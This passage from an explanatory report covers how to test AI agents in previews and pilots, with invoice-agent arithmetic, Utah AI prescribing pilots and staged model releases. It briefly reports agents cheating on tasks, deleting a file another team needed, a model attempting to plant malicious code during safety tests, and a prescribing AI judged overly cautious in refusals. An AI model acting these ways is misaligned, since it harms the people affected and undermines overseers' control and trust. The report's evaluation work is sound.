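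The Department for Business and Trade did more to check what users reported. It gave about 30% of its licences to randomly chosen staff and the rest to volunteers. It also asked users to keep a diary of each task for a week, and counted time as lost if they didn't use Copilot's output or did the task only because they had Copilot. For data analysis, these adjustments reduced the average time saved per task from 2 hours to 0.6 hours.

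The department then watched six people do set tasks with Copilot and five do them without it, and an analyst marked the work without knowing who had used Copilot. Copilot users summarised reports in about 13 minutes, compared with 42 for the others, and got better marks. But they took longer over data analysis, 25 minutes against 21, which conflicts with the time saving in the diaries, and they were less accurate. They made slides faster but with many more mistakes. Eleven people are too few to settle any of this, but the conflict with the diaries is a good reason to run a larger test.

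The licences given out at random were less informative than they could have been because the staff who received them returned only 18% of the diaries. Fewer than one in five of these staff sent in a usable diary, compared with about one in three volunteers. The two groups were about equally satisfied, but randomly chosen staff who disliked Copilot may not have kept a diary.

Copilot may have raised productivity despite the lack of evidence that it did. The department didn't make this a main aim and collected little data on it. Some staff used the time they saved for training or a lunchtime walk, which may be good for them without increasing the department's output.

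The Department for Work and Pensions had the strongest design of the three for estimating time savings. It wrote its analysis plan before collecting data and adjusted statistically for differences between users and non-users, such as grade and type of job. But it gave licences to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, had no measurements from before the trial, and relied on what staff reported.

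Its result also depended on one adjustment. The estimated saving was 10 minutes unadjusted and 11 after allowing for job, age and health, but it rose to 19 when the analysts allowed for interest in AI. They say this is because people keen on AI tend to spend longer on these tasks anyway. That may be true, but the survey asked about interest after months of use, and using Copilot may have increased that interest.

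The 19 minutes also can't be compared with the other trial's 26. It seems to be an average for each of eight routine tasks, because the savings for three of them (searching for information, writing emails and summarising) already add up to 75 minutes. Saving 19 minutes on each of eight tasks would total about two and a half hours a day, yet only 30% of users, when asked directly, thought they saved more than an hour. If a company multiplied either figure by its number of employees, the total would look precise but have very little evidence to support it.

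### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing produced much stronger evidence that a model can do a particular job, although the strongest evidence did not come from the partners. Anthropic launched the project in April 2026, giving about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, so they could find and fix security flaws in important software before attackers exploited them.

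Anthropic reports in *Project Glasswing*, an update from 22 May 2026, that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Several partners told the company that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. The vendor passed on these testimonials without a baseline or a record of the effort involved. A partner that went from 20 bugs a month to 200 may also have put more people on the search.

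Mozilla's experience is firmer evidence. While testing the model, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. Its engineers evidently thought the vulnerabilities were real, since they fixed them. But the two searches covered different versions of Firefox, and Mozilla may have put more effort into one than the other.

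Anthropic also ran the model itself on more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of the serious ones by the time of the update. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real, including 1,094 (62.4% of those checked) that deserved a high or critical rating.

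Outsiders have checked these measured results, so they deserve far more weight than the tenfold claims. With 1,752 cases, random variation would shift the 90.6% by only about 1.4 points either way. How Anthropic chose the cases matters more, and it did not explain its selection. If reviewers began with the clearest reports, the remaining ones will contain more false alarms. The figures also don't measure how many flaws the model missed, or how many a human team with the same budget would have found.

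A flaw also has to be fixed before finding it makes anyone safer. By 22 May, the volunteers and companies that maintain the open-source projects had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported. It was still early, since the usual wait before publishing a flaw is 90 days, but some maintainers couldn't keep up and had asked Anthropic to slow down.

The gap remained in the autumn. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported that people had been able to review only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record, with only 217 marked as fixed.

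VulnCheck, which sells security information, has a count that covers only part of the project. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the count with Anthropic's figures and found the criticism partly justified and partly based on a misreading. Partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix flaws in their own products without any entry in the public record. The whole project had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

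The invoice agent could run into the same bottleneck. If it drafts 1,000 entries a day but the company's clerks can check only 200, the company gets 200 usable entries. Counting drafts would make the agent look five times as productive as it is.

A customer's experience can also be much worse than the average. Anthropic's reported share of real flaws had risen to 94.2% by November, but VulnCheck found that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's new scanning service. This sample from one project is too small to show much about the overall rate, but that many rejections would matter a great deal to anyone in curl's position.

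The partners were not typical software companies either. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) announced about 150 more partners, all of which had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic looked for organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic. This is a sensible way to protect the public, but such organisations probably have more code to search and more security staff to deal with the results than an ordinary business.

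None of these figures measures how a model behaves outside its task. For example, the later Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project during AISI's tests.

### How companies judge agents they already use

Many companies with agents in production have never tested whether the agent works better than what it replaced. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 20 teams and survey responses about 86 agents in production or pilot use, all from April to November 2025. Higher productivity was a reason for building the agent in 80% of cases. But only 39% of teams had compared their agent with an alternative, such as existing software or people doing the work, and 26% said no meaningful baseline existed.

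A baseline can be hard to find. One team's human resources agent replaced a mix of manual steps and older software, so there was no single system to compare it with. A company in that position can still time the whole process, but only before it brings in the agent.

In the survey, 74% of teams had experts or users check the agent's work. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 15 had no benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with known answers). Those 15 used feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users. An A/B test with random groups can be better evidence of usefulness than a benchmark. But if both groups have an agent, the test shows only which version is better, not whether either is worth having.

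Of the respondents who had looked at alternatives, 83% preferred the agent. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because companies would probably have dropped agents that lost the comparison, and those agents would not appear among the deployed ones. Pan and colleagues also acknowledge that many respondents came from their own professional networks. The percentages are also rough, because respondents could skip questions and only 31 answered the one about checking methods.

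Some results appear only after a pilot ends. A team working on insurance approvals learned about mistakes only when they caused financial losses or delays for patients. The survey that accompanied AlphaEval found similar gaps among companies that make AI products, so a buyer can't assume the vendor has done the comparison either.

### A partner test that would answer the question

The invoice agent's vendor could run a partner programme that avoids most of these problems. If it has 400 suitable customers and room for 50 partners, it could choose ten demanding users who will find faults and draw the other 40 at random. It should set quotas for small and large companies and for electronic and scanned invoices, so that the random group resembles the full customer list. Some companies will refuse, and Allcott recommends making an extra effort to recruit reluctant partners. The vendor should also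 publish the number of refusals and report the random group's results separately.

Each partner would first record four weeks of normal work, including staff minutes per invoice, errors and late payments. This baseline shows how the partners differ and how much their work varies from week to week. It isn't enough by itself, because a quiet month after the agent arrives could look like a saving.

During the trial, software would therefore randomly assign each incoming invoice to a clerk working alone or to one working from the agent's draft. Clerks couldn't hold back invoices the way METR's developers held back tasks. An invoice would stay in its original group even if the clerk abandoned the draft and typed the entry by hand, because time wasted on abandoned drafts reduces the agent's usefulness.

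The vendor and partners should agree on the measures before they see any results. The main one could be staff minutes per correct invoice, including time spent checking and repairing entries. Someone who doesn't know which invoices the agent drafted would later check a sample for errors. Adding more measures makes it more likely that one will show a benefit by chance. With 11 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, an agent that made no difference would still have a 43% chance of passing at least one. The Department for Work and Pensions planned 11 main tests, so it used a stricter threshold.

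If the time per invoice has a standard deviation of four minutes, only about 250 invoices in each group are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a saving of one minute. For predicting what other customers will save, the number of partners matters more than the number of invoices. If the true saving varies between companies with a standard deviation of one minute, ten random partners would give an estimate of the average only to within about 0.7 minutes, even if each measured its own saving perfectly. Forty partners would narrow that to about 0.3 minutes.

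In a sandbox-only preview, clerks could instead process copies of last month's invoices, some with the agent's drafts and some without. This would measure speed and accuracy on realistic work, but it wouldn't show whether the clerks would keep using the agent on a busy day when nobody was timing them.

Finally, the vendor should report every partner that drops out, with its reasons and any results it had. Suppose ten of the 40 randomly chosen partners leave, and the other 30 save an average of two minutes per invoice. If the agent saved no time for the ten that left, the average across all 40 is 1.5 minutes. If it added two minutes per invoice for those ten, which might be why they left, the average is one minute, half of what the vendor would report by counting only the partners that stayed.

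## How should an agent move from preview to production?

An agent should move into production in stages, gaining more authority as the evidence from each stage supports it. The company should decide beforehand what evidence would lead it to expand or reduce that authority. If it waits for the results, it will be tempted to set the standard at whatever the agent achieved.

### Four levels of authority

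At the lowest level, the invoice agent reads real invoices and suggests entries but can't write to the ledger, and the clerks do their work as before. At the next level, the agent prepares each entry and the accounting system posts it once a clerk approves it. At the third, the agent posts entries itself and a clerk reviews every one afterwards. At the highest level, clerks review only a sample.

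The table gives criteria that a company with 10,000 invoices a month might choose. A serious error here means a wrong supplier, a wrong bank account, a duplicate entry, or an amount off by more than $100.

| Level | Evidence needed to enter it | What sends the agent back a level | Who approves entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals only | Sandbox tests of accuracy, forged invoices and the production key | A data leak, or an attempt to get round a restriction | Finance manager and head of security |
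| Approval of every action | A full month of proposals with no more serious errors than the clerks make | Clerks miss more than two of 20 planted errors | Finance manager |
| Review afterwards | 3,000 drafts in a row without a serious error, and a successful test of reversing entries | Three serious errors in a month, or one wrong payment | Financial controller |
| Checks on a sample | Three months of full review without being sent back | Two serious errors in four weekly samples | Finance director |

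The riskiest step is moving from approving the agent's actions beforehand to reviewing them afterwards, because mistakes then take effect before anyone sees them. Reviewing an entry later helps only if the company can still reverse it. If the company pays its suppliers on Fridays, the clerks should finish checking the week's entries on Thursday, and the agent's key should never be able to release a payment. The company can't recall an email to a supplier, so emails should need approval for longer.

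One agent can therefore have different levels of authority for different actions. The company might check only a sample of entries under $2,000 from established suppliers, but still have a person approve every new supplier and change of bank details. Pan and colleagues found that most deployed agents work independently for only a few steps before a person intervenes.

The person who approves a wider role for the agent should be accountable for any losses, and should not belong to the vendor or the project team, who want the agent to succeed. Any clerk should be able to narrow the role at once, without a meeting. The accounting system also has to enforce these rules, because at AWS the second approval that should have stopped Kiro's deletion was missing.

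### The invoice agent's numbers

The agent would receive 1,000 invoices in about three days, but the proposals stage should last a full month so that it includes the month-end rush. Clerks should make their own entries before they see the agent's, so that its suggestions don't influence the answers it is compared with.

During the approval stage, the company has to count the errors in the agent's drafts before clerks correct them. The final ledger would look accurate even if the clerks were correcting one draft in ten, and those corrections stop when the agent starts posting entries itself.

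The company can work out an acceptable error rate from its costs. Suppose a clerk's two-minute check of an entry costs $1, an uncaught serious error costs $400, and clerks catch 90% of serious errors. If a fraction p of entries contain serious errors, checking saves an average of 0.9 × $400 × p, or $360p, per entry. This exceeds the $1 cost only if p is above 1/360, or about 0.28%.

After 3,000 drafts without a serious error, the upper limit on the serious error rate is about 0.1%, by the rule of three. At that rate, 10,000 unchecked entries would contain about ten serious errors, costing $4,000, while checking every entry would cost $10,000. The drafts should come from many different suppliers.

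By this arithmetic, the company could go straight from approvals to samples. Three months of full review are still worthwhile because they can catch posting problems that don't show up in drafts, such as an agent entering a bill twice when the ledger is slow to respond. Large invoices should stay at the approval level whatever the error rate, because a single mistake could cost far more than the average mistake.

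Requiring 3,000 drafts without a serious error fails many good agents. An agent that makes one serious error per 10,000 invoices on average has a 26% chance of failing. Allowing at most one serious error in 4,750 drafts gives the same 0.1% upper limit on the error rate and reduces that agent's chance of failing to 8%.

A bad agent can also pass the test if the company keeps trying. An agent that makes a serious error once in 1,000 invoices has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 without one. But if the company restarts the count after every error, the agent has a 46% chance of passing within 12 attempts, which would take little more than a month. The company should restart the count only after it has found and fixed a fault, and should limit the number of attempts.

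### Noticing when the agent gets worse

The conditions for sending an agent back also need to be checked numerically. During full review, three serious errors in a month would be a sensible trigger. An agent with a true serious-error rate of one in 10,000 would reach that threshold by chance in about 8% of months, while one with a rate of one in 1,000 would reach it almost every month, assuming the clerks notice the errors.

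Sampling is much less sensitive. Suppose clerks check 200 entries a week, chosen at random from about 2,300, and two serious errors in four weeks send the agent back to full review. If a software update raises the error rate to 1%, the chance of triggering full review within four weeks is 99.7%. If the rate rises only to 0.1%, the chance is 19%, although about nine serious errors would enter the ledger in that time.

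A random sample is also poor protection against fraud, because it has only a 9% chance of including any particular forged invoice. Besides the random sample, the company should check every entry with an obvious warning sign, such as a new bank account. It should keep the two sets of results separate, because it can use only the random sample to estimate the overall error rate.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

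Utah is using a similar series of steps in medicine. On 5 October 2026, the startup Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which its AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults without a doctor's visit. Subscriptions start at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The app photographs the patient's face, asks about medical history and calculates a severity score (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). It refers severe or complex cases to a doctor.

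ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. The system then prescribes on its own for 500 patients, while a doctor reviews the decisions each day. After that, doctors review a sample each week. Accounts differ on whether the 500 include the first 100, but in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, described them as roughly the next 500.

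If doctors found no errors, the upper limit on the error rate would be about 3% based on the first 100 patients, 0.6% based on the next 500, and 0.5% based on all 600. Whether that is low enough depends on the kind of error. If the service went on to treat 20,000 patients, an error rate of 0.6% would mean 120 wrong prescriptions. If the usual result was irritated skin, many of these patients could report it at the pilot's weekly check-ins, and a clinician could change the treatment.

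Six hundred patients are too few to rule out a rare, severe reaction. If one patient in 10,000 had such a reaction, there would be only a 6% chance of seeing a case among the first 600, while 20,000 patients would include two on average. Protection against severe harm therefore comes mostly from the limits on what the system may prescribe. It offers only treatments applied to the skin and chooses from treatment plans approved in advance.

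Doctors will probably disagree with some of the first 100 prescriptions. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in earlier real cases. If the agreement rate were exactly 96%, four disagreements in 100 would be typical, and the chance of none would be less than 2%. Some disagreements may be differences of opinion rather than errors, so the reviewers need a rule for telling the two apart before they can conclude much from the count.

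### Lessons from two earlier Utah pilots

Utah had already seen this problem with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) puts the company's agreement rate with doctors before launch at over 99%. During the first five months of the pilot, doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but the drop is a good reason not to shorten a pilot's first stage because of good results before launch.

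The agreement rate rose to 97% when Doctronic counted a renewal as appropriate if either the first doctor or a second one approved it. But a second doctor who reviews only disagreements can raise the rate but not lower it. A fairer check would also give the second doctor some of the renewals that the first had approved.

Some of the disagreement was among the doctors themselves. Utah officials reported in *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, that reviewers agreed with the system about as often as they agreed with each other. The invoice agent needs the same comparison, because two clerks may put the same bill in different expense categories.

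Doctors also judged the system "overly cautious" in 31% of the cases it declined to renew. Doctronic can adjust the system to approve more of them, but the earlier agreement rate is weak evidence for those borderline renewals because they would be new decisions.

A second company, Legion, must meet numerical conditions in its pilot for renewing psychiatric drugs, according to a summary from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which runs the state's programme. A doctor checks the first 250 requests before the prescriptions go out, and the agreement rate must be above 98%. For the next 1,000, doctors review the decisions afterwards, and the rate must be above 99%. Monthly random samples follow. Some cases always go to a clinician, including those with any sign of suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy.

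Passing one of these thresholds doesn't establish that the true agreement rate is above it. Legion could pass the 250-case check with four disagreements, an agreement rate of 98.4%, but that result is compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 3.6%. A system with a true agreement rate of 97% would have about a 13% chance of passing. The 1,000 cases that follow reduce the chance that such a system reaches the random-sampling stage.

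### Who decides in Utah

Utah's AI office can't approve a pilot without working with the agency that regulates the profession, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Outside clinicians also review the proposals. The state's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla requires every party to sign any change to the plan, so the company can't expand its role on its own. Nolla must also keep its testing environments separate from production, even though the pilot treats real patients.

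Unlike the software vendors that cap their liability for previews, Nolla may not limit its liability to users for physical, medical or legal harm from the system's output. This gives it a financial reason of its own not to move to production too fast.

The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets either the state or Doctronic end the pilot at any time. If Doctronic breaks its obligations and can't offer an adequate plan to fix the problem, the agreement lapses and the licensing agency can take action. Both provisions stop the pilot altogether. A company also needs ways to scale an agent back without stopping it, or its managers may hesitate to act on a moderate problem.

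The office's *Regulatory Relief Process* asks companies to publish a quarterly report giving the date of each move to a new stage and the results that triggered it. It also asks them to compare the disagreement between AI and doctors with the disagreement among doctors. Vendors of business software could publish the same information about their partner programmes without revealing any customer's data.

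### GPT-6 Astra and releases by type of customer

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages from 3 September 2026, giving more people access rather than giving the model more authority. Astra was the first model to cross the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI limited it to businesses at first so that they could fix weaknesses in their systems, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). An AFP report published by eNCA, *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* (2026), adds that some cybersecurity customers got access first and other paying customers were to follow. People on the free and cheapest plans would not get access.

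This order makes sense if the main danger is what users might do with the model. A security team that finds a flaw in its own software in September can repair it before criminals with a similar tool start looking. But these first customers are among the people least likely to misuse the model, so a month without misuse among them would be weak grounds for opening Astra to everyone. To learn about misuse, OpenAI needs skilled testers to attack the model's safeguards.

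Selected customers are better able to find mistakes the model makes on its own. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged at the launch that a capable model "can still act in ways that go against what the person intended". A business that gives Astra access to its servers needs its own series of steps to address that risk, even if OpenAI has finished releasing the model.

### Evidence for one version and one setting

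Replacing the model inside an agent can change the agent's behaviour a great deal. Gray Swan, an AI security company, publishes safety tests in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One of them measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, using 20 models and 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to free some storage space and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

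| Developer | Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The two Google models' rates differ by a factor of nearly eight, so knowing who made a model isn't enough to predict its rate. These rates come from Gray Swan's scenarios and can't be applied directly to invoices, but a gap that large would be a good reason to test again after any change of model.

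Changing an agent's instructions can also change how it behaves. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), the security company Dreadnode gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions. The models cheated in 33.0% of runs with the ordinary instructions and 8.5% with the strictest ones, which listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure. But four of the models cheated more with a stricter set of instructions. A company that rewrites the invoice agent's instructions to fix one fault could therefore introduce another.

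A system that works well in one setting can have problems in another. Waymo's driverless cars had a good safety record on city streets but had problems on freeways in November 2026.

If the company acquires a subsidiary that buys in another currency, the agent should at first only make proposals for the subsidiary's invoices, while keeping its existing authority over the invoices it already handles well. After a model update, the company could rerun its saved invoices in the sandbox and then require approval for the next 1,000 live drafts. At 10,000 invoices a month, this would add about three days of extra work.

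Nolla may soon face the same question. Fadul hopes to extend the acne service to patients as young as 13, and the company is exploring birth control. A record of successfully treating acne in adults would be useful background for treating it in teenagers, but would provide almost no evidence about prescribing contraceptives.

### Legal routes to supervised testing

A company can test most agents, such as one that enters invoices, without special permission. It needs legal permission when the law reserves a task for licensed people or sets strict conditions that a product must meet before sale. Utah's pilots use a regulatory sandbox, in which the state can relax its own rules but not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's pilot raises the question of whether the system is a medical device that needs approval from the US Food and Drug Administration.

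One of the two main routes in the European Union's AI Act is the regulatory sandbox, covered by Article 57, where a company develops and tests an AI system for a limited time under a plan agreed with a national authority. The authority can suspend the work if it finds a serious risk that cannot be reduced. A company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith avoids administrative fines under the Act but remains liable for damage to others. At the end, the company receives a report it can later use as evidence of compliance.

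Article 60 allows companies to test certain high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and education, in real conditions outside a sandbox. The company must submit a testing plan to the national authority and register the test. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the plan generally counts as approved, unless national law requires an explicit decision. A test can last up to six months, with one extension of up to six more. Participants normally have to give informed consent and can withdraw at any time, and qualified people must oversee the test. The company must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

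The Act, as adopted in 2024, required each member state to have a sandbox running by 2 August 2026, and Article 60 was to apply from the same date. The European Commission proposed changes to the Act's timetable in November 2025, so a company planning a test should check the amended dates and what its own country offers.

An invoice agent is unlikely to count as high-risk, so Article 60 wouldn't normally apply to it. But the article's condition about reversing decisions is a good test for any agent that acts before someone reviews its work. If the company can't undo an action, the agent should still ask for approval before taking it.

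Taking part in a regulatory sandbox doesn't prove that a product is safe. Singh and colleagues conclude that a sandbox can produce supervised pilots and a documented process but can't by itself validate the technology or establish that it is safe to deploy. Utah likewise states in its agreements that it isn't endorsing the product.

### Does approval become routine clicking?

A person who approves hundreds of correct drafts may stop reading them. A clerk who spends two minutes on each draft can approve 240 in an eight-hour day. If one draft in 1,000 contains a serious error, the clerk will see such an error about every four working days. As the agent improves, the clerk gets less practice at catching its mistakes. Approval by a simulated user prevented all harm in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, but a simulated user doesn't get tired or bored.

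Planted errors are the best answer here too, as long as the accounting system blocks them from being posted. Even if the clerks caught all 20 in a month, they might still be missing up to about 14% of similar errors, so the company needs to keep repeating the test and combining the results. It can also require clerks to see the original invoice next to the draft, and it can record how long each approval takes, since a clerk can't check a three-page invoice in two seconds.

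Reducing the number of approvals may also help. A clerk who checks 50 unusual entries a day can spend nearly ten minutes on each. A person asked to approve everything indefinitely may start signing off without checking carefully, which is a reason to move routine entries to a higher level once the evidence supports it.

Others have the opposite worry, that staged releases remove people too early. In a letter to Utah's AI office, the consumer group Public Citizen (2026) warned that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous" when doctors check only an initial group of cases closely. The last stage of Nolla's pilot fits that description. Whether it is dangerous depends on how much a sample would miss and on whether patients report problems that the doctors don't see. Reviewing a random sample large enough to detect a realistic decline in quality could be safer than having inattentive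 reviewers check every case.

### Does commercial pressure set the pace?

Companies have strong reasons to widen an agent's role before the evidence supports it. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. It complained that officials had not consulted it and had let "AI or other financial motivations" override patient safety. The state replied in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that it had no stake in the outcome and that uncertain cases went to a doctor automatically. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* introduces a commentary by the health law scholar Michelle Mello, who criticised how little was known about the system's performance and the lack of any plan for an independent evaluation.

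Later events gave both sides some support. After seven months Doctronic was still in its first stage, with a doctor authorising every renewal, so commercial interest had not rushed it into the next one. The state also removed one drug from the list, began an independent evaluation and set up a joint working group with the board. But most of this came after the system had begun handling patients' requests. An early status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefit, and outside testers had found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit. About 40 new proposals are waiting, so the state will find it harder to give each one as much attention.

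Frontier laboratories face similar pressure. AFP noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both racing to become public companies when Astra came out. That day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thanked users for their patience and said wider access "should be quick". Pachocki said the company had to be willing to slow or withhold further scaling when it wasn't confident enough about safety. Altman justified releasing the model despite the uncertainty by saying that defenders needed tools like it before new kinds of cyberattack arrived. Waiting does have that drawback, but the argument also favours OpenAI's business, which makes published conditions for each stage more valuable.

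A company that buys the invoice agent will face budget pressure to end full review. Checking every entry costs $10,000 a month, and checking 200 a week costs about $870 a month, so most of the savings come only at the last step, when full review stops. Each extra month of full review costs the company about $9,100. The finance director should budget for that cost from the start and shouldn't tie the project team's bonuses to the date when full review ends.
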